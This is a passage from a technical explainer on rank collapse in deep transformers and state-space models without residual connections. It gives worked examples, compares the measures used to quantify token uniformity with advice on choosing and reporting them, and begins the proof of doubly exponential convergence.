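# Rank collapse in deep sequence models without residual connections: what it is and how it is measured

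## How sequence models mix tokens, and what it means for tokens to collapse

A sequence model is a neural network that takes an ordered list of tokens, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, and computes an output such as the next word, a translation or a label. It represents each token as a vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Most layers include a step that mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can depend on whether "river" appears nearby. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, mix tokens with self-attention, while state-space models (SSMs), such as Mamba, use a recurrence that runs along the sequence.

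A layer that replaces each token with an average over several tokens also makes the tokens more alike, and a deep stack of such layers, with nothing to counteract them, makes the tokens practically the same. This is called rank collapse because the matrix that holds the tokens approaches a matrix of rank one as depth increases. In the standard case, all rows of that rank-one matrix are identical. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that this happens in transformers stripped down to their attention layers. They also identified skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, as the main reason ordinary transformers avoid rank collapse.

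### One layer as a matrix product

Take a sequence of N tokens, each with a vector of d entries, and write the vectors as the rows of an N by d matrix X, the token matrix. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, showed that self-attention and SSMs both act on such a matrix through a single multiplication by an N by N matrix. Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues (2024), in *Lambda-Skip Connections*, used this common form to study collapse in both families at once. The mixing step of a layer is

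O = MV.

Here V holds the tokens after a linear map applied to each token separately. Row i of the mixing matrix M contains the weights of the rows of V in new token i.

In self-attention, V = X W_V, where W_V is a learned matrix. The layer also computes two further vectors from each token, a query and a key. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into weights, by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum:

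M = softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d_QK).

Scores of 1.1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. The weights are positive and each row sums to one, so every new token is a weighted average of the rows of V. Most transformers run several heads in parallel, each with its own M, and add the results. Models that generate text from left to right apply a causal mask, which sets the weights on later tokens to zero, making M lower triangular.

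An SSM reaches its mixing matrix by another route. It carries a hidden state h along the sequence and updates it at every token:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, yₜ = Cₜhₜ.

A controls how much of the old state survives, B what enters from the current token, and C what the layer reads out. Substituting the recurrence into itself, from an empty state, gives

y₁ = C₁B₁x₁

y₂ = C₂A₂B₁x₁ + C₂B₂x₂

y₃ = C₃A₃A₂B₁x₁ + C₃A₃B₂x₂ + C₃B₃x₃

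and so on. The coefficients form a lower triangular M, with V = X. In the older, time-invariant SSMs, A, B and C are the same at every step. In selective SSMs such as Mamba the input sets them, so that M depends on the tokens, as it does in attention.

The rows of a self-attention matrix sum to one, but the rows of an SSM's mixing matrix need not, and this difference directly affects collapse. For example, if every A is 0.5 and every B and C is 1, the rows for three tokens are (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.25, 0.5, 1), which sum to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Given three identical tokens, this layer would output vectors that point in the same direction but have different lengths, while self-attention would output three identical vectors.

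### The other parts of a layer

A skip connection adds the layer's input X to its output O, giving X + O. With an adjustable skip strength λ, the result is λX + O; standard models have λ = 1, and λ = 0 means no skip connection. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a fixed length. The full version first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries. A feed-forward layer, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), applies the same small network to each token separately: a linear map, a simple non-linear function and a second linear map. A gate multiplies each entry of a layer's output by a factor that depends on the layer's input. SSM blocks usually have one just before the skip connection.

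None of these parts moves information between tokens. Each applies the same rule to every token, so identical vectors stay identical. Self-attention cannot separate them either, since any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. Later layers of these kinds therefore cannot reverse exact collapse in a transformer. At finite depth, however, the tokens are only nearly identical, and a later layer could in principle magnify the remaining differences.

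### Rank, and two kinds of rank-one matrix

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them can be built from the others by scaling and adding. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has rank two. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (1, 2) has rank one, and so does the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), because its second row is three times the first. In a rank-one token matrix, each token is one shared direction scaled by its own number, so the tokens are identical only if all those numbers are equal.

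The literature often fails to distinguish identical tokens from proportional ones. Dong and colleagues state explicitly that their limit has identical rows. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) restates their result as tokens becoming "perfectly proportional vectors", and equates this with uniform tokens. Arangath Joseph and colleagues also write of proportional tokens, although the quantity they track reaches zero only when the tokens are identical. *KiteNorm* (2026), a paper on normalisation in transformers, measures collapse only by how closely tokens point in the same direction.

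Sometimes the distinction makes little practical difference. Layer normalisation maps (1, 2) and (3, 6) to the same vector, so tokens that differ only in length become identical at the next normalisation. Tokens with opposite signs remain distinct. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised attention model that keeps its skip connection and holds all tokens at a fixed length. It proves that, under certain conditions on the weights, every token ends at one of two opposite vectors, +ξ or −ξ. That token matrix has rank one, but a later layer can still tell the two groups apart.

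In graph neural networks, which mix the vectors of neighbouring nodes much as attention mixes tokens, the vectors can collapse onto a single direction but have unequal lengths. In the widely used graph convolutional network, the dominant pattern makes the length of each node's vector proportional to the square root of its number of neighbours, so a node with four neighbours ends up with a vector twice as long as that of a node with one. Roth and Liebig (2023) used this to argue, in *Rank Collapse Causes Over-Smoothing and Over-Correlation in Graph Neural Networks*, that convergence to rank one is the general phenomenon, and that convergence to smooth or equal rows is a special case that depends on the mixing matrix.

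*Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026), a thesis, uses the distinction to explain conflicting results in that field. Some researchers had proved that networks converge to the unequal rows, while others had observed the same networks converging to equal rows. Both can be true only if the whole matrix shrinks to zero. In the thesis's experiments, the apparent smoothing tracked the shrinking size of the vectors.

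Identical rows are the standard case in self-attention because each row of M sums to one, so M leaves a column of equal numbers unchanged, while repeated averaging gradually removes the other patterns.

### Two tokens, averaged repeatedly

The smallest example has two tokens, x₁ and x₂, and a layer that gives each token a weight of 0.75 on itself and 0.25 on the other. The new tokens are 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ and 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂. Their difference is 0.5(x₁ − x₂), so every layer halves the difference and leaves the mean unchanged. With a skip connection, the layer adds the old tokens back, and the difference becomes (x₁ − x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) = 1.5(x₁ − x₂), so every layer increases it by half.

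| Layers passed | Tokens, no skip connection | Gap in each entry | Tokens, with skip connection | Gap in each entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (8, 0) and (0, 8) | 8 | (8, 0) and (0, 8) | 8 |
| 1 | (6, 2) and (2, 6) | 4 | (14, 2) and (2, 14) | 12 |
| 2 | (5, 3) and (3, 5) | 2 | (25, 7) and (7, 25) | 18 |
| 3 | (4.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 4.5) | 1 | (45.5, 18.5) and (18.5, 45.5) | 27 |

After ten layers without the skip connection, the gap is below 0.01 and both tokens are close to (4, 4). The matrix still has rank two because neither row is an exact multiple of the other. Rank is therefore a poor measure of rank collapse, so researchers use continuous measures of closeness instead.

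With the skip connection (right-hand side of the table), the gap grows by half at each layer but the mean doubles, so the gap relative to the size of the tokens still falls by a quarter per layer, compared with a half without the skip connection. In this example, the skip connection stops the absolute difference from shrinking but only slows the relative convergence. The learned weights can change this. If the linear map reverses the sign of the tokens, so that V = −X, the first layer with a skip connection returns (2, −2) and (−2, 2), because the mean cancels and only the difference between the tokens remains. Without the skip connection, the same reversal doesn't slow convergence, because both tokens change sign and the gap halves as before.

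The example also holds the weights fixed, whereas self-attention recomputes them at every layer. As tokens become more alike, their attention scores even out, so the weights become more equal and the collapse accelerates. This is why the rate in the theorem of Dong and colleagues is "doubly exponential".

### What a model loses

To predict the next word at each position, a language model applies the same output function to that position's vector. If all the vectors are identical, the predictions are too, so the model must give the same probabilities after "The capital" as after "The capital of France is". For the same reason, the model fails at any task that needs different answers at different positions, such as labelling each word with its part of speech.

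Collapse is less likely to harm a task with one answer per sequence, because the shared vector can still vary from one input to the next. Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, found a benefit in partial convergence. In image classifiers with skip connections, they replaced M in some heads with I − M, where I is the identity matrix, so that those heads work on each token's deviation from its weighted average. The patches of an image became more alike in the deeper layers, and accuracy rose from 81.45% to 82.73% on ImageNet with three such heads out of twelve in each layer, and from 75.12% to 77.04% on CIFAR-100 with all twelve. All patches of an image share one label, so there is little need to keep them distinct at the end. Zhang and Papyan did not expect full convergence for language, where neighbouring tokens usually have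 different next words, but a milder concentration of tokens in fewer directions also accompanied better predictions there.

### Names and neighbouring phenomena

Dong and colleagues described self-attention as having a bias towards "token uniformity", a term still used alongside "rank collapse". A third term, "oversmoothing", is older and comes from work on graph neural networks, where researchers have studied since 2018 how repeated mixing makes nodes indistinguishable. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares the process to brushing dabs of paint together until they form swirls and then a single colour. In Lee's account, a skip connection reinforces each token with its own representation after every round of mixing, so the token stays distinct for longer.

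Many authors treat the three names as synonyms, while others distinguish them in conflicting ways. Nguyen and colleagues reserve "oversmoothing" for tokens that become indistinguishable and use "rank collapse" for tokens that converge to a low-dimensional subspace, which may have more than one dimension. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) uses "rank collapse" in a similarly loose sense, for a drift towards a shared subspace, but keeps "oversmoothing" for graphs. "Dimensional collapse" usually means that a few directions account for nearly all the variation, which can happen while the vectors remain quite dissimilar. A claim that a model does or does not collapse is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these quantities was measured.

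Rank collapse also differs from low rank in a model's weights. A value matrix W_V of rank 50 confines its output to 50 directions, but the tokens can still differ by any amount within them. Collapse also doesn't require a low-rank mixing matrix. The matrix in the two-token example has full rank, yet applying it repeatedly still drives the tokens together. Earlier studies had examined the rank of individual attention matrices, whereas the 2021 theorem concerned the output of the entire network.

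Entropy collapse is a separate failure from rank collapse. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) compares the two in untrained networks. When the initial query and key weights are small, attention is nearly uniform, with every entry of M close to 1/N, so all tokens receive almost the same average. When those weights are too large, each row of M puts nearly all its weight on a few tokens, determined by the random initial weights regardless of the input. The entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely they spread, is then close to zero, and training becomes unstable. In experiments with a 60-layer transformer, networks that started in either condition failed to learn. The two failures have different remedies. *Force without transmission* (2026), a study of collapse in small language models, normalised the queries and keys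 to rule out entropy collapse, and still produced networks whose token representations had lost their rank.

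## Measuring how close the tokens are to identical

The matrix in the two-token example still has rank two after any number of averaging layers, and almost any network of finite depth behaves the same way. Arangath Joseph and colleagues point out that matrices of less than full rank have measure zero among all matrices, so a layer's output has full rank with probability one.

Any matrix is a sum of mutually orthogonal rank-one matrices whose sizes are its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and its rank is the number of singular values above zero. The exact rank is hard to compute numerically because rounding errors turn true zeros into tiny positive numbers, so software counts only the singular values above some tolerance. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026), for instance, counts those larger than 10⁻⁴ times the largest. The computed rank depends on the tolerance. In the two-token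 example, σ₂/σ₁ starts at 1 and halves at every layer, so the computed rank falls to one at layer 7 with a tolerance of 10⁻² and at layer 14 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

Some papers still report plain rank. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) describes a simulation in which the rank of the token matrix stayed at 32 with skip connections and fell to 1 without them. This shows that the matrix without skip connections came within the software's tolerance of rank 1, but not how quickly it got there.

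### Distance from the mean token

The most common replacement for rank is the distance between the token matrix and the nearest matrix with identical rows. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, write it as

μ(X) = ‖X − 1γ‖_F, with γ = (x₁ + … + x_N)/N.

Here γ is the mean token and 1 is a column of N ones, so 1γ is a matrix with the mean token in every row. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The measure is zero exactly when all tokens are identical.

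No other choice of shared row gives a smaller distance. For any vector c,

Σᵢ‖xᵢ − c‖² = Σᵢ‖xᵢ − γ‖² + 2(γ − c)·Σᵢ(xᵢ − γ) + N‖γ − c‖².

The middle term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The last term is never negative and equals zero only at c = γ, so the mean token is the minimiser. Expanding the squares also shows that μ² equals the sum of squared distances over all pairs of tokens, divided by N, so it reflects how far tokens are from one another as well as from their mean.

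Dong and colleagues also subtract a shared row, but they measure what remains with a composite of two norms:

‖X‖₁,∞ = √(‖X‖₁ ‖X‖∞).

The combined norm ‖X‖₁,∞ is the square root of ‖X‖₁‖X‖∞, where ‖X‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute values and ‖X‖∞ is the largest row sum. If R is the deviation before an attention layer, the bounds on the deviation after it are proportional to ‖R‖₁²‖R‖∞ in one norm and ‖R‖₁‖R‖∞² in the other. Multiplying these bounds and taking the square root gives a bound on the combined norm proportional to the cube of ‖R‖₁,∞, so the proof can apply the same bound again at the next layer.

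The composite is not a true norm because it violates the triangle inequality, which requires that the size of a sum never exceed the sum of the sizes. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) each have a composite size of √2, about 1.41. Their sum has rows (2, 1) and (1, 0) and a composite size of 3, which is more than the sum of their sizes, about 2.83.

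Wu and colleagues call μ mathematically equivalent to the composite measure of Dong and colleagues. The two give different numbers, but each bounds the other. The composite measure lies between μ/√min(N, d) and (Nd)^¼ μ, by standard inequalities between matrix norms. For 128 tokens with 768 entries each, it is between 0.09 and 17.7 times μ. If one measure falls to zero exponentially with depth, so does the other, but the heights of two published curves are not comparable when one uses μ and the other uses the composite measure.

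Wu and colleagues also give a more general argument for exchanging measures. Suppose that another measure μ′ is zero exactly when all tokens are identical, and that it is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that it never changes by more than L times the Frobenius distance between two matrices. Since μ′(1γ) = 0,

μ′(X) = |μ′(X) − μ′(1γ)| ≤ L‖X − 1γ‖_F = Lμ(X).

Any proof that μ falls to zero at some rate then also proves the same for μ′. The inequality works in only one direction, so a guarantee that μ stays large doesn't carry over to μ′ in the same way. The inequality also excludes every measure that doesn't depend on overall scale. Such a measure keeps its value as the whole matrix shrinks towards zero, while μ vanishes, so no constant L can satisfy the inequality.

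### Removing the effect of scale

Halving every token vector halves μ but leaves the angles between the tokens and the ratios of their lengths unchanged, so the tokens are no more alike than before. A layer with small weights can therefore lower μ without any collapse, and a layer with large weights can keep μ from falling during one.

*Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (Zhang, Higham and colleagues, 2025) criticises distance measures because they reach zero both when the vectors align and when the whole matrix shrinks to zero. A hundredfold drop does not necessarily mean that either is close to happening. The paper attributes much of the decay reported for very deep, untrained graph networks to small initial weights. It also proves that in a linear graph network with random weights, the features can grow without limit while a single rank-one pattern increasingly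 dominates them.

Dividing by the size of the whole matrix removes the problem. The relative measure is

r = μ(X)/‖X‖_F,

which lies between 0, for identical tokens, and 1, for tokens whose mean is zero. In the two-token example with a skip connection, μ rises from 8 to 27 over three layers while r falls from 0.71 to 0.39.

Dong and colleagues plotted a relative measure of this kind, in their composite norm, for each layer of three language models. In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) track what they call token similarity, which is the squared size of the shared part divided by the squared size of the whole. It equals 1 − r², so it rises to 1 as r falls to 0.

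### Token alignment

Many papers compare directions instead of distances. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Token alignment τ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of different tokens.

The measure comes from the theory of random networks. In *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) define the correlation of tokens i and j in a sequence as E⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ / √(E‖xᵢ‖² E‖xⱼ‖²), where E is the average over random initial weights. Earlier work had used the same formula to compare two separate inputs. *KiteNorm* averages the correlation over pairs of tokens and replaces the expectation with values from the trained model. With one sequence and one set of weights,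 the correlation is then the ordinary cosine.

For tokens of length one, alignment and distance carry the same information. The squared length of the sum of all tokens is N from the tokens themselves plus N(N − 1)τ from the pairs. Dividing by N gives N‖γ‖² = 1 + (N − 1)τ. Since μ² = ‖X‖_F² − N‖γ‖², and ‖X‖_F² = N,

μ² = (N − 1)(1 − τ).

Dividing by N gives r² = (1 − 1/N)(1 − τ). Wang and colleagues use an equivalent formula to convert their token similarity into a correlation between tokens.

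Because the identity relates τ to the square of the distance r, tokens can still differ noticeably when their alignment τ is close to 1. With 128 tokens, r is 0.31 at τ = 0.9. At τ = 0.99, r is still 0.10, so the differences between tokens are about a tenth of the size of the whole matrix.

The identity also shows that μ depends on sequence length and on how the tokens are normalised. At a fixed alignment, μ grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so longer sequences appear less collapsed. Wu and colleagues normalise each token to length 1, and Wang and colleagues to length √d. With 768 entries per token, μ for the same arrangement is 27.7 times larger under the second convention, while r and τ do not change.

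*KiteNorm* uses alignment because it has a direct geometric meaning, and notes that other collapse measures behave similarly in practice. The identity guarantees this similarity when tokens have equal length. However, *KiteNorm* measures tokens after the skip connection's addition and before normalisation, where their lengths can differ, so the agreement there is only empirical.

### Three pairs at the same distance

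When the token vectors differ in length, the measures can give completely different results. Each pair of tokens below has μ = √2, because each token is at distance 1 from the pair's mean.

| Tokens | Exact rank | μ | Relative measure | Cosine | μ after rescaling both to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (3, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
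| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | −1 | 1.41 |

Of these three pairs, (10, 1) and (10, −1) are the most alike by the relative measure, yet they form the only matrix of rank two. The tokens (1, 0) and (3, 0) form a rank-one matrix and have fully collapsed by cosine similarity, and they become identical once a normalisation rescales them to the same length. The tokens (1, 0) and (−1, 0) also form a rank-one matrix, but they are as far apart as two tokens of length one can be.

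State-space models (SSMs) can produce tokens that differ only in length, such as (1, 0) and (3, 0). This happens in the earlier three-token SSM example, where the alignment is exactly 1 but r is 0.21. Whether that counts as collapse depends on whether a normalisation follows.

A model can have a small relative measure without having lost information. Adding the same large vector to every token pushes r towards 0 and τ towards 1 but leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, and a later linear map can project out the added direction or subtract the vector with a bias. Wu and colleagues found both high cosines and full rank in pretrained models.

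### What an average hides

An average cosine can miss a collapse that affects only part of the sequence. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* describes such a collapse in GPT-2, where a group of tokens had cosine 1 with one another while others remained distinct. If 64 of 128 tokens are identical and the rest are perpendicular to them and to each other, τ is only 0.25.

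The spread of the cosines reveals this kind of partial collapse. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) reports their mean, 95th percentile and standard deviation over a sample of 2,048 representations. When half the tokens in a sequence have merged into one vector, about a quarter of all pairs have cosine 1, so the 95th percentile is 1.

Opposite groups cause another problem. If 64 tokens equal +ξ and 64 equal −ξ, the positive and negative cosines nearly cancel and τ is −0.008, about the same as for tokens pointing in random directions. Wu and colleagues average the absolute values of the cosines, which gives 1 here because all the tokens lie on one line. That average is also 1 when all the tokens are identical, so the signed average is needed to distinguish the two cases.

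### Counting directions

Measures based on singular values estimate how many directions the tokens occupy. The simplest is the smallest singular value, which is zero when the matrix lacks full rank. Wu and colleagues use it to confirm that computed full rank is not rounding noise. It changes when the tokens are rescaled, and in a sequence with fewer tokens than vector entries, two identical tokens make it zero, however different the others are.

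Effective rank takes all singular values into account. It turns them into fractions pₖ = σₖ/Σσ and computes

exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ).

If m singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the result is m. If one is much larger than the others, the result is close to 1. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) tracks a normalised version of this measure across the layers of twenty-one models and also reports mean pairwise cosine.

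The stable rank is ‖X‖_F²/σ₁², the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It also equals m when m singular values are equal and the rest are zero, but small singular values contribute much less to it. Another common measure is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ are the variances along the principal directions. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports both effective rank and participation ratio, because effective rank is sensitive to the many weak directions and participation ratio to the few strong ones.

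The gap between these measures can be large. Suppose that half the variance lies in one direction and the other half is spread evenly over 100 more. If the λ are the squared singular values, the stable rank is 2, the participation ratio is 4, and the effective rank computed from the λ is 20. All three would fall to 1 if the weak directions vanished, but with those directions present, a paper could describe the matrix as nearly collapsed or fairly diverse, depending on the measure.

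Names add to the confusion:

- **Effective rank.** *The JEPA Paradox in Language* and the post-training paper compute it from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squared singular values of the centred matrix. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* uses the same name for its count above a tolerance. For the tokens (10, 1) and (10, −1), without centring, the formula with plain singular values gives 1.36, the formula with squared ones gives 1.06, and the count gives 2.
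- **Stable rank.** Zhang and colleagues call ‖X‖_F²/σ₁² the "numerical rank" and use "stable rank" for (Σσ)²/‖X‖_F². The same two tokens have a value of 1.01 by one definition and 1.20 by the other.

A matrix of near-identical tokens has stable rank close to 1, but so do some matrices whose tokens are very different. The largest singular value is at least √N times the length of the mean token, so the stable rank of the token matrix is at most 1/(1 − r²), which approaches 1 as r falls to 0. However, the opposite tokens (1, 0) and (−1, 0) also give a stable rank of 1, with r = 1. The rank-one distance in *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* is designed to measure closeness to any rank-one matrix, regardless of scale, so it too can be small when the tokens are far from identical.

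### Centring changes the question

Subtracting the mean token before computing a rank removes the part that all tokens share, so the rank describes only how the differences between tokens are arranged. *Force without transmission* uses the stable rank of the centred token matrix and counts a network as collapsed when the value in its last block falls below 1.5.

The paper interprets a value of 1 as all tokens pointing in one direction. After centring, it means the deviations from the mean lie along one line. The tokens (0, −50), (0, 0) and (0, 50) have a centred stable rank of exactly 1, although they are far apart. Any two distinct tokens also have a centred stable rank of 1, because two points always lie on a line, so all three pairs in the table score 1.

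Tokens can also be nearly identical when the centred stable rank is high. The tokens (100, 1, 0), (100, −1, 0), (100, 0, 1) and (100, 0, −1) have a centred stable rank of 2, the maximum for deviations in two dimensions, even though their relative measure is 0.01 and every cosine exceeds 0.999. For exactly identical tokens, the centred stable rank is undefined because its numerator and denominator are both zero.

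*Force without transmission* has other evidence that its networks had collapsed, since their loss was close to that of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. Without such evidence, a paper that reports a centred rank should also report μ or r.

Centring affects cosines in a similar way. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* computes cosines before and after centring, because a shift shared by all vectors can dominate the raw values. Raw cosines are the ones that measure rank collapse, since it concerns that shared part, and centring leaves only the remaining differences between vectors.

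### Which measures track performance

Zhang and colleagues tested how well different measures correlate with accuracy in graph neural networks. They trained two types of network on seven datasets at eight depths between 2 and 24 layers, with ten runs per setting, and correlated accuracy with the logarithm of each measure at the last hidden layer. The average correlation was 0.91 for effective rank and 0.84 for ‖X‖_F²/σ₁², but only 0.16 for a measure based on the cosines between neighbouring nodes.

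One of the two types, the graph attention network, has mixing matrices whose rows sum to one, as in self-attention. For these networks, μ² is one of the distance measures compared. Its correlation with accuracy was between −0.72 and −0.96 on all seven datasets, so μ tended to be larger in the networks that performed worse. Anyone using μ alone would have concluded that the failing networks kept their nodes the most distinct.

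The comparison is weaker evidence about the relative measure. Zhang and colleagues include a normalised version of this distance, with an average correlation of −0.45, but the formula they print divides a squared distance by an unsquared norm, so it still depends on scale. A correlation across depths also cannot show that low rank caused the loss of accuracy, since depth changes many other things. The task was to label nodes in graphs, so the ranking of measures may differ for language models.

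### Choosing and reporting a measure

No single number covers every use, but most questions have a suitable measure.

| Question | Suitable measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does μ fall at the rate a theorem predicts? | μ on a logarithmic scale, in the theorem's norm | Whether the whole matrix is shrinking or growing |
| Are the tokens becoming identical relative to their size? | Relative measure r | Whether later layers can still use the remaining differences |
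| Do the tokens point the same way, whatever their length? | Token alignment τ | Differences in length; opposite groups that cancel |
| Have some of the tokens merged? | Upper percentiles of the cosines | Differences in length |
| Is the matrix close to rank one of any kind? | Uncentred stable rank or rank-one distance | Whether tokens are identical, proportional or opposite |
| How many directions do the differences between tokens use? | Centred stable rank or effective rank | How large those differences are |

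The relative residual r and the distribution of cosines are a good minimum set of measurements for rank collapse in the standard sense. A centred rank is also useful when the tokens are close together but still distinct, because it shows whether their remaining differences span many directions or only one.

Authors should also state whether they measured before or after normalisation, the length to which normalisation scales each token, and where in the layer they measured. Position matters because the output of attention alone can be far more uniform than the sum after the skip connection.

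The measure should be computed within each sequence and then averaged over sequences. If every sequence has collapsed to its own single vector, pooling tokens from many sequences mixes those different vectors and can produce a high rank despite the collapse. Papers vary widely in how many sequences they use. Dong and colleagues averaged over 32 excerpts of 128 tokens, and Wu and colleagues averaged over 3,000 of the same length. The number and length of the sequences should be reported, along with the spread of the measure across them.

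Readers should also be able to tell whether a curve follows the layers of one network or compares separately trained networks of different depths, and whether the weights are trained or random. In either case, it helps to include a baseline, such as the value for the input tokens or for a healthy network of the same size. Any claim of recovery should be reported with the model's loss, because in *Force without transmission*, networks regained their rank while their loss stayed above that of healthy ones.

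## Why stacked self-attention makes tokens identical

A self-attention network with one head, L layers and nothing else computes

X_L = M_L ⋯ M₂M₁ X W₁W₂ ⋯ W_L,

where M_l is the mixing matrix of layer l and W_l its value matrix. The matrices to the left of X combine tokens, and those to the right change each token separately. If the product M_L ⋯ M₁ has identical rows, the tokens are identical whatever the value matrices are, so the main question is how fast that product approaches identical rows.

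### Averaging with independent weights

A matrix is row-stochastic if its entries are non-negative and each row sums to one. All self-attention matrices are row-stochastic, and so are their products, because a weighted average of weighted averages is also a weighted average.

Suppose every entry of M is at least ε. Then

M = ε11ᵀ + (1 − Nε)M′,

where M′ is also row-stochastic. The first term gives every token the same vector, so only the second can keep tokens apart. In each column of the token matrix, the gap between the largest and smallest entry shrinks to at most 1 − Nε of its previous size. In the earlier two-token example, ε is 0.25 and N is 2, which gives exactly the halving seen there. If the same ε holds at every layer, the gap shrinks by at least a fixed ratio per layer, which is exponential convergence. Anthonisse and Tijms proved a general result of this kind in 1977.

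The fixed ε is a mixing condition, and convergence can fail without one. Softmax weights are always positive, but they can approach zero with depth. If the attention weight between two tokens is 4⁻ˡ in each direction at layer l, the gap between them shrinks by factors of 0.5, 0.875, 0.969 and so on. The product of these factors approaches 0.42, so even an infinite stack leaves 42% of the original gap.

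*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves collapse for a single attention matrix applied repeatedly. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a positive row-stochastic matrix has 1 as its largest eigenvalue, with the all-ones vector as its eigenvector. All other eigenvalues are smaller in absolute value, so repeated multiplication removes everything except the component that all tokens share. The paper extends this to different layers because a product of positive row-stochastic matrices is also positive and row-stochastic. This argument covers a fixed block of layers repeated forever, but not an endless sequence of changing layers, where the weights could fade as in the example above.

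### Why self-attention can be faster

In a transformer, each mixing matrix depends on the tokens it is about to mix. Take the tokens (1, a) and (1, −a), let the score of one token for another be their dot product, and let the value matrix be the identity. The first token's scores are 1 + a² for itself and 1 − a² for the other. Softmax ignores the shared 1, and the difference between the two weights is tanh(a²), the hyperbolic tangent of a². The new tokens are (1, a′) and (1, −a′), with

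a′ = a tanh(a²).

Starting from a = 1, the table compares this network with one that keeps the weights of its first layer throughout.

| Layers passed | a, weights recomputed | Weight on own token in the next layer | a, first weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.398 | 0.579 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.502 | 0.442 |
| 4 | 0.00024 | 0.50000003 | 0.336 |
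| 5 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.5 | 0.256 |

With fixed weights, a falls by 24% at every layer, but when the weights are recomputed, each layer mixes more evenly than the last. For small a, tanh(a²) is approximately a², so a′ is approximately a³. One factor of a comes from the values the layer averages, and the other two come from the scores, which are products of two token vectors.

Dong and colleagues' theorem generalises this cubing to any number of tokens and heads. Repeated cubing gives exponents of 3, 9, 27 and so on. The convergence is called doubly exponential because the exponent itself grows exponentially with depth.

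### The proof

Write the token matrix as X = 1x̄ + R, where the row vector x̄ is a token common to all positions and R is the deviation from it. With W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ, the scores before division by √d_QK are

X W_QK Xᵀ = 1x̄W_QK x̄ᵀ1ᵀ + R W_QK x̄ᵀ1ᵀ + 1x̄W_QK Rᵀ + R W_QK Rᵀ.

Softmax is shift-invariant: adding the same number to every score in a row multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by their sum. The terms 1x̄W_QK x̄ᵀ1ᵀ and R W_QK x̄ᵀ1ᵀ are constant along each row, so they have no effect. What remains is

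M = softmax(1ρ + E), with E = R W_QK Rᵀ/√d_QK.

Here ρ is a single row of scores, the same for every token. Biases in the queries and keys change only ρ.

If E were zero, every row of M would equal q = softmax(ρ), and a single layer would make all tokens identical, even if q put most of its weight on one token. Collapse therefore requires only that all tokens distribute their attention in the same way, whether or not that attention is uniform.

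The next step bounds the effect of E. Let δᵢ be the largest difference between two entries in row i of E. Adding E to the scores multiplies each weight in row i by a factor between e^(−δᵢ) and e^(δᵢ). As long as δᵢ is at most 1.256, e^(δᵢ) is at most 1 + 2δᵢ, so

|Mᵢⱼ − qⱼ| ≤ 2δᵢqⱼ.

Since each row of M sums to one, mixing leaves the common token unchanged:

MX = 1x̄ + MR = 1(x̄ + qR) + (M − 1q)R.

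The term 1(x̄ + qR) has identical rows, so the new deviation comes entirely from (M − 1q)R. This contains R once directly and twice more through E. In the composite measure ‖·‖₁,∞ introduced earlier, the result after the value matrix is

‖R′‖₁,∞ ≤ (4γ ‖W_QK‖₁ ‖W_V‖₁,∞ / √d_QK) ‖R‖₁,∞³.

The 4 combines the 2 in the bound on the weights with another 2, because the difference between two entries of E can be twice the size of either. The factor γ, which has nothing to do with the mean token that Wu and colleagues call γ, accounts for differences between rows of E. It is any number that satisfies

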